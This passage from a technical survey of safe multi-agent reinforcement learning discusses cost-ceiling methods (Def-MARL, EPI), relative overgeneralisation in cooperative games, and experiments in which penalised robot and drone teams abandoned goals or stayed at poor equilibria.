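Zhang and colleagues add a buffer, ξ, to allow for errors in the local critic. They define the safety measure to be −0.5 or less when an agent is safe and 0.5 or more when it is not. During execution, each agent looks for a ceiling at which its predicted worst violation is at most −ξ, instead of at most zero. The researchers tested four values of ξ on a task in which three agents spread out along a line while avoiding obstacles and each other.

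| Buffer ξ | Agents that stayed safe throughout | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 (used in the main experiments) | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

A larger buffer improves safety but raises the cost, much as a larger penalty weight does, though the trade-off is mild. From the smallest buffer to the largest, the cost rises by about a quarter while the share of unsafe agents falls from 6.6% to zero. At the standard setting, some agents still break a constraint that is supposed to hold at every step.

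The designer must also choose the range of ceilings for training. Zhang and colleagues set z_min to −0.5. In the simpler simulations, they calculated z_max from the highest cost they thought possible at each step. They then varied z_max on a task where three agents must cover a set of goals.

| z_max relative to the standard value | Agents that stayed safe throughout | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93.8% | 0.152 |
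| 0.5 | 98.0% | 0.155 |
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.162 |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 0.165 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.228 |

The range of ceilings used in training can be off by up to 50% in either direction with little effect. If the range is much too small, the right ceiling can lie outside it, and the agents then rely on predictions for ceilings they never trained with. If the range is twice as large as it should be, few training runs have a ceiling near the right one, and the team becomes too cautious.

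Communication had little effect in small teams. On six tasks with three agents each, exchanging ceilings changed the safety rate by at most 1.1 percentage points, and neither version was consistently safer. With three training runs and 32 starting positions, as in the main experiments, the largest difference amounts to three agents out of 288. The task cost was slightly higher with communication on all six tasks, as expected when every agent adopts the highest ceiling.

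Larger teams benefited more from communication. Zhang and colleagues tested a policy trained with eight agents on teams of up to 512, at the same density. With 512 agents, 99.5% stayed safe without communication and 99.9% with it. Communication therefore reduced the average number of agents that became unsafe per run from two or three to about 0.5, and it also lowered the task cost.

### A version for continuous time

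Def-MARL makes decisions at fixed intervals, which works poorly for some fast or irregular systems. In continuous time, the lowest achievable cost from each state satisfies a differential equation, and a neural network can learn this cost by reducing the error when its estimate is substituted into the equation. A hard constraint makes this difficult because the cost can jump between neighbouring states, for example where a robot passes the last point at which it could still brake. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes these jumps by using a value function that depends on both the state and the ceiling z, and is continuous.

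In continuous time, the ceiling falls at the rate of the task cost, with a correction for discounting. Under standard smoothness assumptions, Wang and colleagues show that the lowest ceiling with a value of at most zero equals the constrained optimum, as in discrete time. They also prove that repeated updates of the value function converge when computed exactly, but the proof doesn't cover neural network training. If each update has an error of up to ε, the final error can be as large as ε/(1 − γ^Δt), where Δt is the time step. With γ = 0.99, this is 100ε for a step of 1 and about 1,000ε for a step of 0.1.

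Their algorithm, EPI, also chooses the ceiling, z, differently. Wang and colleagues argue that random ceilings add noise to training and that searching for z at every step of execution is too slow for real-time control. EPI therefore calculates z during training from its two critics, neither of which takes z as an input. If the critics predict that the current team is safe, z equals the team's own predicted cost. If they predict a violation, no ceiling is feasible, so EPI sets z to the top of its range. In practice, training reduces violations while the team is unsafe and reduces cost once it is safe, much like Chen and colleagues' method without multipliers.

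In one training run, the ceiling was still at its maximum after 1,000 episodes because the agents often broke the constraint. After 12,000 it switched back and forth, and after 23,000 the agents stayed safe and the ceiling fell smoothly as they approached their targets. The finished policy does not use z, so the agents have nothing to search for or communicate. However, the ceiling reflects only what the current team can achieve, so a team that has settled on "stay" gets a ceiling of ten minutes, not seven.

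Wang and colleagues compared EPI with five other methods on six navigation and pursuit tasks and on simulated walking robots whose joints are divided among several agents. EPI had nearly the lowest cost and the lowest rate of violations in every scenario. A method with random ceilings, modelled on Def-MARL, often got stuck. In one task it avoided the obstacles but failed to reach the goal. They had adapted all the competing methods to continuous time, so this does not show that random ceilings are worse in Def-MARL's own setting.

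Another test of EPI used two masses attached to springs, where one mass must not move past the other. EPI's values and actions closely matched a reference solution. A version that instead added a collision penalty to the cost had unstable actions, and its values were so far off that they had to be divided by 20 to fit on the same plot. The reference solution is not necessarily the constrained optimum, because it corrects the best unconstrained action just enough to keep the masses in order at each moment.

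When Wang and colleagues trained with a ceiling z below the calculated one, violations rose sharply while the cost fell only slightly. A ceiling that was too high led to fewer violations but a higher cost. EPI has no weight between cost and safety, but it has three weights that balance different errors in its critics. Wang and colleagues set these by testing a grid of values, and making any one of them much larger worsened the results.

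EPI also tolerates only small disturbances. Random noise with a variance of 0.1 barely changed its cost or its violations, but variances of 0.5 and 1 made the policies unstable, and some failed completely. Wang and colleagues think this happens because their method has no explicit model of uncertainty.

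## Why a team can settle on a worse joint policy under the right objective

An exact penalty or the epigraph form can give the training objective the right optimum, but a team of learners may still settle on a worse joint policy. One reason is that each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. While the others are still learning, an agent's part of the best joint policy can look like a mistake, and the agent may abandon it.

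### Equilibria in a team with one reward

When all agents share one reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can raise the reward by changing only its own policy. If one could, the resulting joint policy would be better than the best one, which is impossible.

Many equilibria are not the best joint policy. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) describes two agents with two actions each. Suppose they receive a reward of 10 if both choose the first action, 5 if both choose the second and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching choices are equilibria. A team that has settled on the second action gets half the reward it could, but an agent that switches alone lowers the reward from 5 to zero.

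Claus and Boutilier proved that simple learners in repeated games of this kind almost surely reach an equilibrium, but their theorem does not guarantee that it is the best one. The agents must keep trying every action while gradually exploring less, and their learning rate must fall at a suitable pace. The theorem applies both to agents that track only the value of their own actions and to agents that observe each other and track the value of every combination of actions.

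### A penalty that changes only what the team learns

In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two agents each choose left, middle or right, and k is a negative number:

| | Partner: left | Partner: middle | Partner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | k |
| Middle | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right | k | 0 | 10 |

For example, two robots might be carrying a crate past a pillar. They earn 10 if they choose the same side and incur the penalty k if they choose different sides and hit the pillar. "Middle" means putting the crate down, which earns 2 if both robots do it.

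The best joint reward is 10 for every negative k, because robots that pass on the same side never incur the penalty. Both robots choosing middle is also an equilibrium for every k, because a robot that switches while the other stays earns 0 instead of 2. The penalty therefore changes neither the optimum nor the three equilibria in which the robots don't randomise.

The penalty k affects which action looks best to an agent whose partner is still choosing at random. Left and right each earn (10 + 0 + k)/3 on average, while middle earns 2/3, so middle has the highest average payoff once k is below −8.

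| k | Left or right, random partner | Middle, random partner | Deviations needed to leave middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 29% |
| −5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 44% |
| −8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 67% |
| −10 | 0 | 0.67 | no amount is enough |
| −100 | −30 | 0.67 | no amount is enough |

The last column covers a later stage, when the partner has settled on middle but sometimes tries left or right, each equally often. It shows how often the partner must deviate for the first agent to earn more by leaving middle. Even without a penalty, the partner must deviate in more than 29% of rounds. When k is −10 or lower, no amount of this random exploration makes leaving worthwhile.

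Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of several penalties k, ranging from −100 to 0. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached one of the two best equilibria. Claus and Boutilier explain that at k = −100 the agents are virtually certain to settle on both choosing middle. Agents with a value for every combination of actions did little better than agents without these values. Such an agent has the correct value of 10 for both choosing left, but it weights that value by how often its partner has chosen left so far.

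This is a reason to be cautious about very large penalties, even when the best policy avoids violations completely. In the wider doorway without noise, "orderly" stays optimal however large the weight is, but a very large weight can make it much harder to learn, because the robots' early attempts to cross involve contacts before they have learned to take turns.

### Relative overgeneralisation

Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as occurring when agents prefer a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's action in the worse equilibrium does better when paired with arbitrary actions by the others.

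A team can settle on a worse joint policy even without a penalty. In one example, two agents earn 10 if both choose action a, 5 if both choose b and 7 if both choose c. They earn 6 if one chooses b and the other c, and nothing if only one of them chooses a. With a partner who chooses at random, a earns 3.33 on average, b earns 3.67 and c earns 4.33. Agents that choose actions by these averages tend to settle on c and earn 7 instead of 10. Penalties make the problem worse because they lower the average of any action that requires coordination.

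Many learning algorithms are prone to relative overgeneralisation. Policy gradient methods change each policy in the direction that seems to improve the reward. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) describes these methods as local search among joint actions and shows how relative overgeneralisation keeps them from coordinating better in continuous games. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found the problem in both policy gradient methods and methods that learn the value of actions.

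Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent can treat the other agents as part of its environment only while their policies are frozen. Training each agent separately is often justified by this assumption, which is false when the other agents are learning too. In the penalty game, an agent quickly learns to choose left if its partner is frozen and always chooses left, but two agents that start learning together never face such a partner.

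### Judging an action by its best result

Most remedies make agents optimistic about their partners. An agent can judge an action by the best reward that action has earned rather than by its average reward. Left is then worth 10 and middle is worth 2, whatever the value of k.

Claus and Boutilier tested three optimistic ways of exploring in the penalty game with k = −10. Purely optimistic agents did poorly because left and right looked equally good to them, so they could not coordinate on one. When the agents also considered how likely the partner was to make the matching choice, they reached one of the two best equilibria every time. Agents that mixed optimistic and ordinary estimates also succeeded, and they earned more while learning. Claus and Boutilier call these experiments preliminary, and the methods require agents that can observe each other's actions.

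Wei and Luke compared methods for agents that cannot observe each other's actions. The baseline was Q-learning, which moves its estimate of an action's value a little towards each new result. Distributed Q-learning changes the estimate only if the new result is better. Hysteretic Q-learning also changes it after a worse result, but by a smaller amount. Wei and Luke's own method, lenient learning, ignores most worse results at first and gradually counts more of them.

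Each method was tuned separately for each game and run 10,000 times. The test games included the penalty game and Climb, both by Claus and Boutilier. In Climb, agents often move step by step to a suboptimal equilibrium. In the noisy version of Climb, rewards vary at random but keep the same averages.

| Method | Penalty game: runs solved | Climb: runs solved | Noisy Climb: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
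| Q-learning | 9,997 | 1,661 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,558 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,999 | 9,016 |

A second equilibrium does not always trap a team, since well-tuned Q-learning almost always solved the tested version of the penalty game. But it failed in most runs of Climb, where the optimistic methods almost never did. When rewards were noisy, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning lost most of their advantage because they overvalued actions that had produced high rewards by luck.

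The same weakness makes optimism risky when the penalty represents a safety limit. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 in four runs out of five and leads to a collision worth −100 in the fifth. Its average is −12, but distributed Q-learning would value it at 10. Training makes bad results rarer when an inexperienced partner causes them but not when the environment does, and an agent that sees only its own actions and rewards cannot easily tell the two causes apart. Lenient learning uses timing to separate them, since most of the partner's mistakes occur early.

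Agents can also lose a good joint policy after finding it. If each of ten agents explores in 10% of steps, all ten follow their learned policies in only 35% of steps. In the other steps, the agents that did not explore may still incur a penalty and lower their estimates of good actions. Wei and Luke observed runs in which agents had found the best joint action and then abandoned it for this reason. In their method, agents stop exploring completely at a certain point, which prevents many of these losses but not all.

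Later remedies use different ways to keep promising joint actions in play:

- Shi and Liu first train the team on versions of the task with a modified reward, then carry over the learned values and stored experience. In the penalty game, one could start with k = 0 and introduce the penalty once both agents choose the same side.
- Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent sample several possible next states and learn from those with the highest estimated value.
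- *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces S2Q, which keeps a list of good alternatives to the current best joint action. The agents communicate during training so that they can try an alternative together.

Trying alternatives together matters more as teams grow, because agents that explore independently are less likely to try the same new action at once. If each agent explores in 10% of steps and picks one of three actions at random, it explores a particular action in one step out of 30. Two agents explore that action together about once in 900 steps, and five agents do so about once in 24 million.

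The theory behind these remedies is less developed than the experiments. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most optimistic methods as heuristic and proposes deriving optimism from formal risk measures instead. *Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) claims a provable way to avoid relative overgeneralisation. It distinguishes cases that occur when agents update their policies from cases that occur when they execute them.

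### What a shared limit adds

A safety limit can create poor equilibria even when the task has no others. Suppose two agents draw power from one supply. The first agent controls its share x and the second controls its share y, both between 0 and 1. The team has to

maximise 2x + y subject to x + y ≤ 1.

Without the limit, each agent would take as much as possible whatever the other did, and the only equilibrium would be (1, 1). With the limit, the best choice is (1, 0), which earns 2. At (0, 1), the team earns 1, but neither agent can improve the result alone. The first agent would break the limit if it increased x, and the second would lower the reward if it reduced y. Neither agent can improve the result alone at any other point on the line x + y = 1 either, so all points on this line are equilibria, with rewards from 1 to 2.

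Game theorists call such a point a generalised Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that respects the shared limit and that no agent can improve by changing only its own part without breaking that limit. The constrained optimum is always one of these equilibria, for the same reason as before. The difficulty in this example is that the first agent can take more power only if the second gives some up. Relative overgeneralisation plays no role, since both agents know exactly what their actions are worth.

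A linear penalty on the excess can remove the poor equilibria if its weight β is moderate. Training then maximises 2x + y − β max(0, x + y − 1).

| Penalty weight β | Best choice | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (1, 1), which breaks the limit | (1, 1) only |
| Between 1 and 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) only |
| Above 2 | (1, 0) | Every point with x + y = 1 |

Every weight above 1 makes the penalty exact, but a weight above 2 brings back all the poor equilibria. With a weight of β = 1.5, a team at (0, 1) can improve in two steps. The first agent raises x to 1, which increases the objective from 1 to 1.5. The second agent then lowers y to 0, which increases it to 2. With β = 3, the first step would lower the objective from 1 to 0.

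The team breaks the limit at (1, 1), so if a method forbids all violations during training and changes one agent at a time, the team can leave (0, 1) only if the second agent first lowers y, which reduces the reward. The agents could instead move together in small steps, with x rising as y falls, which keeps the team within the limit and improves the reward at every step. Centralised training allows such joint changes, but many safe methods update the agents in turn.

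### What safe multi-agent methods prove

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) updates agents one after another and keeps each new policy close to the old one. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler successor, MAFOCOPS. For potential games, Alatur and colleagues propose CA-CMPG, and Jordan and colleagues propose iProxCMPG. For hard constraints, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) proposes multi-agent dual policy iteration.

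| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | Improvement and feasibility at every update | Known value functions, full observation |
| MAFOCOPS | Approximate feasibility, through a bound on the worst violation | Feasible current policy, small updates |
| CA-CMPG | Approximate Nash equilibrium within the limit | Finite states and actions, feasible starting policy |
| iProxCMPG | Approximate Nash equilibrium within the limit | Finite states and actions, shared view of the state, technical conditions on the constraint |
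| Dual policy iteration | Generalised Nash equilibrium | Deterministic environment, finite states and actions, full observation |

None of these guarantees ensures that the team reaches the global optimum. A team that stayed at (0, 1) forever would satisfy both of MACPO's guarantees, since its reward would never fall and it would never break the limit.

MACPO's guarantees are also weaker in practice than in theory. Du, Gou and Cai (2025) point out in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* that these guarantees depend on known value functions and that the method does not account for agents with only local observations. Zhao and colleagues add that MACPO's approximations often make an update infeasible, so the algorithm needs extra steps to recover. According to Li and Azizan, MACPO is not guaranteed to converge.

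MAFOCOPS avoids some of these approximations by first calculating the best update and then training the network to match it. The practical version still departs from the theory, which would recalculate two parameters at every update. Zhao and colleagues fix one of them and simplify the rule for the other by dropping a term that is hard to estimate, because this worked well in their experiments.

In each round, CA-CMPG adopts only the single-agent change that helps most. It covers the power example if x and y are the probabilities that each agent switches on. From (0, 0), CA-CMPG would choose the first agent's change and reach the optimum. From (0, 0.5), it would also choose the first agent's change, but then stop at (0.5, 0.5) with a reward of 1.5. From (0, 1), it would stop immediately. The starting policy therefore determines how good the equilibrium is.

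The loss can also be small. In an example by Alatur and colleagues, which also has a duality gap, two agents choose between two actions. They earn 3 if both choose the first action, 4 if both choose the second and 2 if they differ. The constraint is that they both choose the second action in at most half of rounds on average. If both always choose the first action, they are at an equilibrium and earn 3. At the constrained optimum, each agent chooses the second action with probability about 0.71, and the team earns about 3.09, only 3% more.

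Jordan and colleagues use "global convergence" to mean reaching an approximate equilibrium, which may not be the best one. In the power example, iProxCMPG has an advantage over methods where agents take turns because it changes all agents' policies at the same time, so the team can move from (0, 1) towards (1, 0). In games where the reward depends on how the agents' actions combine, simultaneous changes can still end at a poor equilibrium.

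Li and Azizan give each agent two policies, one for safety and one for the task. The safety policies determine the states from which the team can stay safe indefinitely. The task policies then improve the reward using only actions after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. The algorithm changes one agent at a time, so with five agents and ten actions each, it compares 50 options per state instead of 100,000.

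The drawback of this saving is that the team may reach a poor equilibrium twice, first for safety and then for the task. Suppose two robots must both grip a beam to stop it from falling. If neither grips it, neither can improve safety by gripping alone, so letting the beam fall is an equilibrium for safety. The algorithm may then classify the situation as unsafe even though the team could hold the beam. Li and Azizan acknowledge that their method may not find the largest safe region or a global optimum. For large problems, they use a neural network version that replaces the strict choice of safe actions with a multiplier, so the convergence proof does not cover it.

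### When the best joint policy is within reach

With full observation and no shared limit, a planner can treat the team as a single controller. In the penalty game, the planner would compare all nine combinations and pick one worth 10. Garrido-Merchán notes that this gives the right value but does not determine which of several equally good joint actions each agent will choose. The planner must therefore also tell the agents whether to go left or right.

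When agents have private observations, one can convert the team problem exactly into a single-agent problem whose states summarise what may have happened and what each agent may have observed. Solving that problem yields the best joint policy. However, Garrido-Merchán points out that the conversion requires known probabilities for how the environment changes and what the agents observe. It is therefore a planning tool, usable for learning only under further assumptions. The conversion also doesn't remove the steep growth in computation that Bernstein and colleagues proved for teams with partial views.

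With a shared limit, the best plan may also require a shared random signal, as in the narrow doorway. The power example is easier because the agents' contributions to the reward and to the limit add up. When the multiplier λ is between 1 and 2, the first agent's best choice is full power and the second's is none, whatever the other does. If λ starts at zero and rises each round by 0.3 times the excess, both agents take full power for the first four rounds, until λ reaches 1.2. The second agent then switches off, which removes the excess, so λ stops changing and the team is at the constrained optimum.

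## What penalised teams did in experiments

The most detailed published example of penalised teams failing at their task comes from a simulation called Corridor. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare fixed penalties and multipliers with Def-MARL, their algorithm for finding the lowest cost ceiling that a safe team can meet. The penalised teams left an agent behind or ignored their goals altogether. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a change in the optimum, but their cost and constraint functions suggest that this change explains only part of the result.

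### The Corridor task

Three round agents start on one side of a narrow corridor, and three goals lie on the other side. Each agent has a radius of 0.05, and the area is 1 unit wide. The corridor is less than 0.2 wide, so two agents cannot pass side by side. Each agent controls its own acceleration and can observe or communicate with anything within a distance of 0.5. An episode lasts 128 steps of 0.03 seconds each, or just under four seconds. The agents have to divide the goals among themselves.

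The task cost depends on how far each goal is from its nearest agent. At every step it equals

The average, over the three goals, of the smallest value among the agents of [0.01 × distance + (0.001 if the distance exceeds 0.01) + 0.0001 × acceleration²].

The first term falls as an agent approaches the goal, and the second drops to zero when an agent is almost at the goal. The third adds a small amount when an agent accelerates. The total is lowest when a different agent is at each goal.

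For two agents, the safety measure h is 0.1 minus the distance between their centres, plus 0.5 if they overlap or minus 0.5 if they do not. It is calculated the same way for an agent and an obstacle, and the team's h is again the highest value of any agent.

The teams with a fixed penalty minimised the task cost plus β max(h, 0), summed over the episode, with β set to 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5. They trained with InforMARL, an algorithm that lets agents share information through a graph neural network. Two other teams used MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a multi-agent version of PPO. Their multipliers started at 1 and 5.

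These multipliers hardly changed during training, because Zhang and colleagues kept the step size of 10⁻⁷ from the algorithm's official implementation. Over the 200,000 training steps in Corridor, a multiplier updated at every step would rise by only about 0.01 if the team had one step of contact per episode throughout. The two teams' penalties were therefore effectively fixed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value largely determines the multiplier in these runs.

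Every method was trained with three random seeds, and each trained team was tested from 32 starting positions, for 96 test runs per method. All methods used the same type of neural network and the same number of updates.

### What the teams did

The Def-MARL team covered all three goals. The team with β = 0.02 and the team whose multiplier started at 1 each left one agent behind. The team with β = 0.5 and the team whose multiplier started at 5 abandoned the goals and only avoided contact.

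Zhang and colleagues present these outcomes as pictures of the agents' final positions, with none for the middle weight of 0.1. They do not count how many of the 96 runs ended in each way, so the experiment shows that penalised teams can behave like this, but not how often they do. They also report averages for Def-MARL in Corridor, where its task cost was 0.247 and 97.9% of its agents (282 of 288) stayed safe throughout.

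Across all eight simulated tasks, teams trained with light penalties generally had low costs but frequent violations, while those trained with heavy penalties were safe but had high costs. No single penalty setting worked well on every task. Def-MARL used the same settings throughout and was as safe as the most cautious baselines, at a much lower cost.

The multipliers and the fixed penalties are not on the same scale. Under the published formula, a multiplier of 1 would weigh violations twice as heavily as β = 0.5, but the team with that multiplier behaved like the team with β = 0.02. The implementation probably rescales the two parts of the objective before adding them, so calculations with the published functions apply only to the teams with a fixed penalty.

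Increasing the multiplier's step size did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tried a step size of 0.003, the smallest at which the algorithm did not ignore the safety limit. Training became unstable, and this version had the worst results on the three-agent navigation tasks. On a task where each agent has its own goal, they applied the multiplier to the worst violation in an episode instead of the sum of violations. The team was unsafe with a step size of 0.1. Training was unstable at 0.2 and 0.3, where the final cost was much higher than Def-MARL's and the multiplier kept rising.

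### The price of a missed goal

Zhang and colleagues do not compare the penalties with the cost of a missed goal, but their functions allow the comparison. If one goal stays 0.5 away from the nearest agent for 100 steps, the cost is (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.001)/3 = 0.002 per step, or about 0.2 in total. If all three goals are missed by the same distance, the total is about 0.6. The acceleration term is too small to matter here.

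During contact, h is at least 0.5, so one step of contact costs at least half the penalty weight.

| Penalty weight β | Minimum cost of one step of contact | Steps of contact that cost as much as one missed goal | Steps of contact that cost as much as three missed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The cost of a missed goal is lower than this for two reasons. Training discounts later costs by 1% per step, which reduces the 0.2 to about 0.13. The cost also depends only on the nearest agent, even if that agent is already covering another goal. If an agent sits on a neighbouring goal 0.2 away, the cost of the missed goal is halved. With both adjustments, one missed goal is equivalent to about six steps of contact at the lightest weight and a quarter of a step at the heaviest.

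### Did the penalty change the optimum?

Zhang and colleagues write that the penalty changed the optimum, so the lightly penalised teams left one agent behind to reduce their safety penalty. They add that the heavier penalty changed it so much that only safety counted.

A crossing without contact has no penalty at any weight, which is a problem for this explanation. Suppose all three agents cross in turn without touching anything and each covers a goal. If the third agent instead stays behind while the other two move exactly as before, the task cost is the same at first and higher once the third agent would have been the nearest to a goal. The penalty cannot fall, because it was already zero. The full crossing therefore has the lower total whether β is 0.02, 0.5 or 500.

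The same argument holds for this kind of penalty in general. The best safe policy incurs no penalty, so neither the total cost nor the task cost of the penalised optimum can be higher than that policy's. If the penalty is too light, the optimum can therefore be unsafe, but it cannot be worse at the task than the best safe policy. A team following that optimum would cross too boldly, but it would not give up a goal.

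This reasoning assumes that the agents can cross without contact during training. PPO agents choose their actions partly at random while they train, and this experiment included a small bonus for randomness. An agent in the middle of the corridor has less than 0.05 of clearance on each side, so random actions could push it into an obstacle. These contacts would count in the training objective, like those from the slipping wheels in the doorway example.

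Noise could explain the behaviour of the heavily penalised team. At β = 0.5, crossing is not worthwhile for an agent that averages more than 0.8 steps of contact on the way, and discounting lowers that threshold. At β = 0.02, the third agent would need between 6 and 20 steps of contact before crossing stopped being worthwhile. That is a lot for random slips, so noise is a weaker explanation for the agent that the lightly penalised team left behind.

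A failed search fits that case better. Suppose two agents have crossed the corridor and are sitting on two goals, and the third goal is 0.2 away from the nearer of these agents. The last agent is still behind the corridor, 0.8 away from the third goal. The task cost stays the same until the last agent has travelled 0.6, because another agent is nearer to that goal before then. Even at full acceleration, this takes about 37 steps, and any of them may lead to contact. The critic can learn that these steps lower the cost later, but only if the agent sometimes completes the journey while exploring.

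Leaving an agent behind can therefore be a local optimum even without a penalty. A heavier penalty makes that optimum harder to escape, much as in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, because early attempts to cross involve more contacts than later ones.

Def-MARL's own results provide a rough check on the heaviest penalty. If each of its six unsafe agents in Corridor was in contact for ten steps, the average penalty at β = 0.5 would be about 0.16 per episode. Adding the task cost of 0.247 gives a total of about 0.4, compared with about 0.6 over 100 steps for a team that ignores all three goals. On this assumption, the heavily penalised team would have done better on its own training objective by copying Def-MARL. The comparison is rough because the contact time is a guess and the tests may have involved less random behaviour than training did.

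The caption under the pictures makes a weaker claim than the main text, attributing the different outcomes only "(partly)" to training on a different cost function. The arithmetic supports this qualification. Failed search probably played a large part, and noisy actions may have shifted the optimum at the heaviest weight.

Scoring Def-MARL's policy on the penalised team's training objective, with the same discounting, starting positions and random actions as in training, would settle the matter. If Def-MARL had the lower total, the penalised team had missed a better policy that was available to it. If the penalised team had the lower total, abandoning the goal did score better than that crossing under its objective. Repeating the comparison without random actions would then show whether noise was responsible. The published figures are not enough for this test because they give the share of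 agents that stayed safe but not how long the others were in contact.

### Drones left behind without a penalty

Zhang and colleagues also tested Def-MARL on Crazyflie drones, which are small quadcopters. They compared it with model predictive control, a standard method in which a planner uses a model of the drones to optimise their next movements and replans as they move. The trials included no penalised teams, so they don't test penalties directly, but they show what can happen when the task cost contains no penalty.

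In the drone version of Corridor, three drones had to pass through a narrow gap and cover three goals. A run counted as successful if the drones covered all the goals and stayed safe throughout. Each method started from 16 random initial conditions.

| Controller | Goals assigned in advance? | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | No | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| One central planner | No | 0 of 16 | 0% |
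| One central planner | Yes | 14 of 16 | 87.5% |
| A separate planner for each drone | Yes | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |

The central planner used the same task cost as Def-MARL and treated collisions as constraints. It controlled all the drones together, so coordination was not a problem, but it still failed every time. Typically, it sent only the drone closest to the goals through the corridor and left the others behind. Zhang and colleagues explain that the planner gets stuck in local optima because the cost depends only on the drone nearest to each goal, which makes it highly non-convex.

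Assigning a goal to each drone changes the cost so that every drone can lower it by moving forward. This change alone raised the planner's success rate from 0% to 87.5%, which is strong evidence that the shape of the task cost caused most of the failures. In the two remaining failures, one drone still got stuck behind the corridor.

Def-MARL succeeded without assigned goals, even though its agents acted on local information. Its advantage over the central planner with assigned goals is less certain. If the two methods were equally reliable, both of the two failures in 32 runs would still be the planner's about one time in four. Def-MARL also had the harder task, since its agents had to divide up the goals themselves.

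The separate planners failed for a different reason. Each one assumed that the other drones would keep flying at their current velocity. This was sometimes wrong, so some drones came too close to each other. They did not physically collide, because the safety radius was larger than the drone, but their planning problems no longer had a solution and they could not reach their goals.

Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine runs with seven drones in the same space, which made the area much more crowded. Zhang and colleagues had only seven drones, so they could not test a larger team. A laptop did the computing for all the drones and simulated distributed control by giving each policy only the information its drone would have.

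A second task, Inspect, produced a similar failure. Two drones had to keep a moving target in view while staying out of a zone around it. Obstacles sometimes blocked the view, so a single drone could not watch the target all the time. Def-MARL's drones learned to wait on different sides of an obstacle and take turns. The central planner moved only the nearest drone. As in Corridor, the planner's cost function depended mainly on the drone with the better view, so a small movement by the other drone barely changed the cost.

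With Def-MARL, the target was out of both drones' sight for an average of 85.5 time steps, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for separate planners. Def-MARL and the central planner were safe in all 16 runs, but the separate planners were safe in only seven. With separate planners, both drones chased the target without dividing the work.

### An earlier study with two agents

Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022) describe another way for agents to be too cautious in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two agents that each had to reach a landmark on a plane. The safety rule required the sum of the two agents' four coordinates to be at most zero. The landmarks were placed so that the agents would break this rule if both reached them. Each agent had to give up some of its own reward or rely on the other to do so.

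The penalty weight was a multiplier that changed during training. In the standard version, the multiplier applied to the sum even when the sum was negative, so an agent could reduce its penalty by moving further into the safe region, as with the weighted sums earlier. Tabas and colleagues compared this with a penalty on only the part of the sum above a chosen level. The modified penalty was meant to control the average severity of the worst 10% of outcomes (conditional value at risk).

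In five training runs, the standard penalty led to a policy described as overly conservative. The agents took little risk but earned less reward than with the modified penalty. Rewards first rose as the agents learned to head for their landmarks, then fell as the agents learned to back away.

The standard penalty keeps the average of the sum at or below zero, while the modified one allows it to exceed zero by a certain amount. A team that obeys the first limit can look too cautious by the standard of the second, so this result does not show that the standard penalty missed its own constrained optimum. The study mainly shows how much the choice of what to measure can affect the agents' behaviour.

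Changing the multiplier also makes the critic's estimates of future reward outdated. Tabas and colleagues therefore trained separate estimates for the reward and the violation, and combined them using the current multiplier. In their tests, this gave the agents safer policies throughout training.

They leave open how much each agent gives up to meet a shared limit. In a simplified version of their example, only the final positions count, and the second agent's reward falls three times as fast with the squared distance from its landmark. With the same multiplier for both, the first agent stops three times as far from its landmark as the second. The team meets the limit, but the first agent gives up much more of its own goal. Their agents had separate rewards, so this is not the same as a team with one reward leaving a member behind.

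### Larger teams and heavier penalties

Du and colleagues reported in 2025 on simulations in which each agent had to reach its own goal while avoiding obstacles and other agents. Two algorithms, InforMARL and RMAPPO, used a collision penalty equal to half the reward for reaching a goal. When the researchers increased the penalty further, safety did not improve and the rewards failed to converge.

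They compared these algorithms with two that used a limit on collisions, RMACPO (a version of MACPO with memory) and their own method, SS-MARL. A test counted as successful if all agents reached their goals. The table gives the success rate over 100 tests, with the average number of collisions in brackets. The results for SS-MARL and RMACPO are for the versions in which all agents share one policy.

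| Method | Treatment of collisions | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | Limit | 100% (2.1) | 93% (4.1) | 3% (7.0) |
| InforMARL | Penalty | 98% (3.9) | 52% (11.7) | 0% (14.0) |
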